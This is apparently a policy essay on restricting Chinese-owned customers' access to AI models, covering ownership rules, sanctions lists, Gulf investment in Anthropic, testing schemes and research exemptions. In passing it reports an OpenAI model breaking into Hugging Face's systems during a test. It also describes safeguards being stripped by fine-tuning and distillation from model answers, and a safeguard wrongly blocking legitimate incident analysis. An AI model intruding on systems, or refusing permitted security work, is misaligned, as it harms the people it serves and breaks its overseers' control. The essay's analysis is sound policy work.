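Location is easy to check but also easy to fake. The Next Web reported that Google sells its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong but concedes that geography is a limited barrier. Nationality is much harder to check, as the June 2026 directive showed. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman thought that checking it quickly was nearly impossible for such a widely distributed product.

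Filters that judge customers by use also make mistakes, even if they seem fairer than rules based on ownership. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with an American hosted model, but the model's safeguards mistook the request for hacking and blocked it. The company then did the work on its own machines with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The block led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model, although no rule about nationality or ownership was involved.

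A capability test probably works best alongside another test. Chris McGuire's proposal combines it with an ownership test, withholding only the most advanced models from Chinese firms. The Singapore office could then run its payroll on an older version of Claude, but a police contractor could also use that version to sort intercepted messages unless the supplier monitored use. The threshold would also have to keep rising. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, as UK AISI estimates, then by August a model worth restricting in January may be no better at it than one anyone can download for free.

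### Working out who owns a customer

Suppose that a company in Shenzhen owns 51% of B, a holding company, and B owns 51% of C, which runs the payroll office. The Shenzhen company's share of C's profits is roughly 26% (0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601). But it can outvote B's other shareholders, and B can outvote C's, so the Shenzhen company can decide who runs C. If the chain had two more companies, also with 51% stakes, the Shenzhen company would still control the last one, with a share of less than 7% of its profits.

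Anthropic's wording supports the chain-of-control reading. The phrase "directly or indirectly" could fit either calculation, but the rule denies access to organisations whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from unsupported regions, and gives majority ownership as an example. Anthropic also justifies the rule by citing Beijing's power to compel companies. That power depends on who can give C's managers orders, and hardly at all on who receives the dividends. Anthropic would therefore presumably refuse C, although it has published no worked example.

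The US Treasury would get the same answer if the Shenzhen company were under sanctions. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks any entity in which sanctioned persons together own 50% or more. OFAC's *Featured FAQs* explain that indirect ownership means ownership through another entity that meets the same 50% test. OFAC applies the test to each company in turn instead of multiplying the stakes, so B meets it through the Shenzhen company's 51% of B, and C meets it through B's 51% of C.

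The Commerce Department modelled its export rule, the Affiliates Rule, on the Treasury's rule. China's commerce ministry called the export rule an abuse in 2025. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, says the ownership calculation "resets" at each level. In its example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, which owns half of a fourth. The rule covers the fourth company even though the listed companies' combined indirect stake in it is only 25%.

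Anthropic's rule differs from these government rules in ways that matter to particular customers:

- Exactly half is enough for the Treasury and Commerce, while Anthropic's example requires more than half. An equal joint venture between a Chinese carmaker and a German one might therefore pass Anthropic's test, unless the Chinese partner controlled it in some other way.
- The Treasury and Commerce count ownership and ignore control. A listed company that has a minority stake and picks the board does not automatically bring its affiliate under the Commerce rule, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains, though the exporter should look more closely. Anthropic's rule covers control as well.
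- The Commerce rule applies only to foreign entities. Anthropic's applies wherever the customer operates, so it also excludes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ohio.

The largest difference is that the government rules start from a blacklisted owner. Anthropic's rule doesn't require one, so it excludes many more companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

Under the Commerce rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign customer has to find out how much, and has to get a licence if it can't. This takes work, and the department acknowledges that opaque structures and poor ownership data in some jurisdictions can make it difficult. Banks already employ people to trace ownership for sanctions compliance, but a software company with many small customers may have to rely on what they declare, even though those with something to hide can give false information.

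A government can also suspend a rule as part of a deal with another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls, published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it within six weeks. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to it in exchange for Beijing suspending limits on rare earth exports. That may have been a good trade, but if the subsidiaries covered by the rule were dangerous before the suspension, they are just as dangerous during it.

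### The Pentagon's list

A list saves the supplier from investigating each customer. The best known is the Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may list a company if Chinese military or security bodies own it or are affiliated with it, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. The company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The 8 June 2026 update added 48 subsidiaries of companies already on the list and 17 parent companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, the carmakers BYD and NIO, and the robot maker Unitree.

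The list doesn't by itself stop anyone from selling to these companies. It began as a way to embarrass them and their business partners, and Congress has since attached restrictions that mostly concern government spending. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it may not sign contracts for goods or services that include anything from those companies, except components.

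An AI supplier could still choose to refuse everyone on the list, but the list is a poor guide to which customers to refuse. The June additions include two solar manufacturers but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation in February. The Pentagon also removed ten entities because it decided that they did not operate in the United States. That is a sensible reason under the statute, but it isn't evidence that any of them has fewer military ties than before.

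Listing decisions can also be hard to follow. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a similar update and deleted it immediately without explanation. That version appeared to drop two large Chinese memory-chip makers, both of which are on the June list. A listed company can sue, as Alibaba has, though American judges have so far upheld the Pentagon's use of the law.

Lists can also provoke retaliation. On 22 June China announced restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes them as a probable response to the Pentagon's update. Anthropic's ownership rule had drawn only a mild response at a press briefing.

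### Money from the Gulf

Critics ask why Anthropic disqualifies customers for Chinese ownership when it takes money from other authoritarian states. On 3 September 2025, the day before Anthropic announced the ownership rule, Semafor reported in *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had become an investor. Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that the fund also joined the next two rounds, of $30 billion and $65 billion.

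MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, joined the $65 billion round as well. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national security grounds. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) called Abu Dhabi a "repressive dictatorship" and pointed out that it was now one of Anthropic's owners.

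In a 2025 message to staff, which WIRED obtained, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would "enrich dictators". He added that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The American Bazaar reported that he thought the company needed the capital to stay competitive and wanted the investment to be narrow and purely financial.

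Supporters of this position distinguish investors from users. An investor supplies money and gets a share of the profits, but doesn't get Claude's weights or any say over what Claude will refuse. A user gets Claude's abilities, which the ownership rule is meant to keep from Beijing.

Anthropic's share structure partly supports this distinction. A single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders' share on those matters. Anthropic's treatment of minority stakes in its customers is also consistent with the distinction, since a Singapore start-up with a passive Chinese investor holding 10% can still buy Claude.

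Investors can also have influence without votes, because a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars has reason to keep them happy until the next round. This worry is smaller now that Anthropic has listed on Nasdaq and can raise money from the public. The listing also brought MGX a gain of $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. That gain should trouble anyone who finds the complicity argument persuasive, even though enriching a government helps it less directly than building its surveillance software.

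The distinction between investors and users also fails to explain how Anthropic treats customers from the Gulf. Its regional blocks don't cover the Emirates, so a company that Abu Dhabi owned outright could apparently buy Claude. Abu Dhabi could presumably compel that company to help its security services, much as Beijing could compel a Chinese one. Misuse doesn't explain why Anthropic treats the two countries differently either, since it linked an influence operation run on its models to Emirati officials.

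Unlike the Emirates, China is America's main rival in AI, and its laboratories are close enough to the frontier to shorten the American lead by copying. If that is the real reason for the ownership rule, people who accept the argument about the lead can defend it. But the rule would then be aimed at a competitor, whereas Amodei told ChinaTalk that his concern was about a form of government. To apply that concern consistently, Anthropic would have to use the ownership test on Gulf state companies too, or explain why their governments' power over them is less dangerous.

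### Admission by safety test

*Regulate, Don't Ban* (August 2026) proposes judging AI models by what they can do rather than where they come from. Testers would check whether each sufficiently capable model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it might escape human control. Models that passed, including Chinese ones, could be sold in the United States, and the government could withdraw approval if later testing found a flaw. The testers might be CAISI and a network of approved auditors or, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, an industry body under government supervision. The article's long-term goal is for a neutral international agency to do the testing, with China helping to write the standards.

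This proposal concerns Chinese models entering the American market, which is the reverse of Chinese customers buying Claude. But the same reasoning applies to customers, because their identity matters less when the safeguards work. The June directive ended roughly this way, after Anthropic had built a better filter.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for such a scheme, because withdrawing approval from Kimi K3 would not recall the copies already downloaded. An attacker could also remove the safeguards that testers had examined. According to UK AISI findings that Gomes cites, this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. Criminals would use a model whether or not it had American approval, so the scheme would mainly affect law-abiding companies.

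A safety test for exports can show that Claude refuses to help with weapons. But a laboratory can still improve its own model a great deal by training it on Claude's harmless answers, so the test offers very little to someone who supports restriction mainly to protect the lead in AI.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also starts with testing, but as preparation for restrictions. CAISI and its foreign counterparts would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results. The article puts CAISI's cost at $60 million a year, less than the low hundreds of millions that Anthropic said it lost by refusing Chinese-owned customers. Government scientists would then write voluntary standards, which cloud companies and federal buyers could require in their contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting models that the evidence showed to be risky.

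The article gives two precedents for that last step. In 2024 the department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. In 2025 the department defined a category of technology for internet-connected cars and banned technology in that category if its supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Test results could help define such a category for AI models, but a rule like the Kaspersky ban would not need them.

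The article proposes that any model meeting the standards should count as safe, whatever its origin, but it also recommends that the United States weaken Chinese developers by cutting off their chips and stopping distillation. These proposals are in tension, because Moonshot would have little reason to cooperate with American testers if it expected Washington to work against it whatever they found. The proposed standards would also measure agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That is a reasonable concern for a search engine, but a model could fail because of its account of Tiananmen Square and still be safe to use for payroll.

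### Vetted and monitored access

Anthropic already chooses customers individually for its strongest models. It supplies Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which it extended in 2026 to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. A team can investigate 150 organisations properly, but not every small business that wants to use AI, so this approach suits a few dangerous models better than a whole product range. It also favours well-known organisations. A small hospital may need Mythos to find security flaws in its network as badly as a large bank does, but have nobody with the time or contacts to apply.

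Vetting also leaves open who decides whether a customer passes. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions a theory that the June directive came about because Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Anthropic gives a different account, and Froman doubts that anyone will ever know the real reason. If the theory is true, a customer in an allied country passed Anthropic's vetting but failed the government's, under criteria that nobody had published.

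A monitored, subsidised service of the kind Gomes describes would be for people with more ordinary needs, who might otherwise run an unmonitored model. Such a service is becoming more affordable. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But unmonitored models are getting cheaper for the same reasons, so the subsidy would have to buy something besides a low price, such as better models or technical support.

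The supplier of a monitored service would also find it hard to let companies safely train models on their own material. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customisation service, using ten harmful examples and less than $0.20. A supplier would have to inspect customers' training data or refuse to let them train models, and the customers who most wanted control would probably leave.

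Privacy is another obstacle for Chinese-owned firms. The Singapore office handles salaries and bank details, and its parent may not want an American company reading them. American voters may also not want to subsidise the service. A more realistic version would let such firms buy older models without a subsidy, under closer monitoring. Gomes expects people determined to avoid oversight to leave anyway, so the service would mostly retain harmless and careless users.

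### Exempting safety researchers

Anthropic's announcement of the ownership rule included no exception for research. A narrow exception would help Chinese safety researchers who now rely on resellers. Anthropic could open accounts for named university groups and let them test publicly available models for deception, resistance to shutdown and weak safeguards. In return, the researchers would agree not to train models on the answers and to report any serious flaw privately before publishing it. The Commerce Department's exemptions for named organisations using Mythos 5 are a loose precedent.

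Beijing could compel these researchers too, so a university group that found a way around Claude's safeguards might have to give it to a security agency weeks before telling Anthropic. But the agency could also find such a method itself, through the false accounts that state-linked users already open, and then Anthropic would never hear of it.

Distillation is easier to limit, because a research account can have a quota. A quota of 20,000 requests a year for each group, for example, may be enough for a reasonable study of jailbreaks, and is less than a tenth of 1% of the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June complaint about Alibaba. But it is more than an eighth of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, so a laboratory that borrowed several groups' accounts might still find them useful. Anthropic would need to watch for requests that looked more like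 training data than experiments.

Choosing the groups would be the hardest part. Some Chinese safety research groups have direct government ties, and a rule excluding all those with such ties might leave out the people whose findings Beijing would trust. Anthropic could begin with research on controlling AI, which reveals little about weapons, and with a few groups that already publish with Western colleagues. It would soon find out whether they reported flaws as promised and stayed within their quotas.
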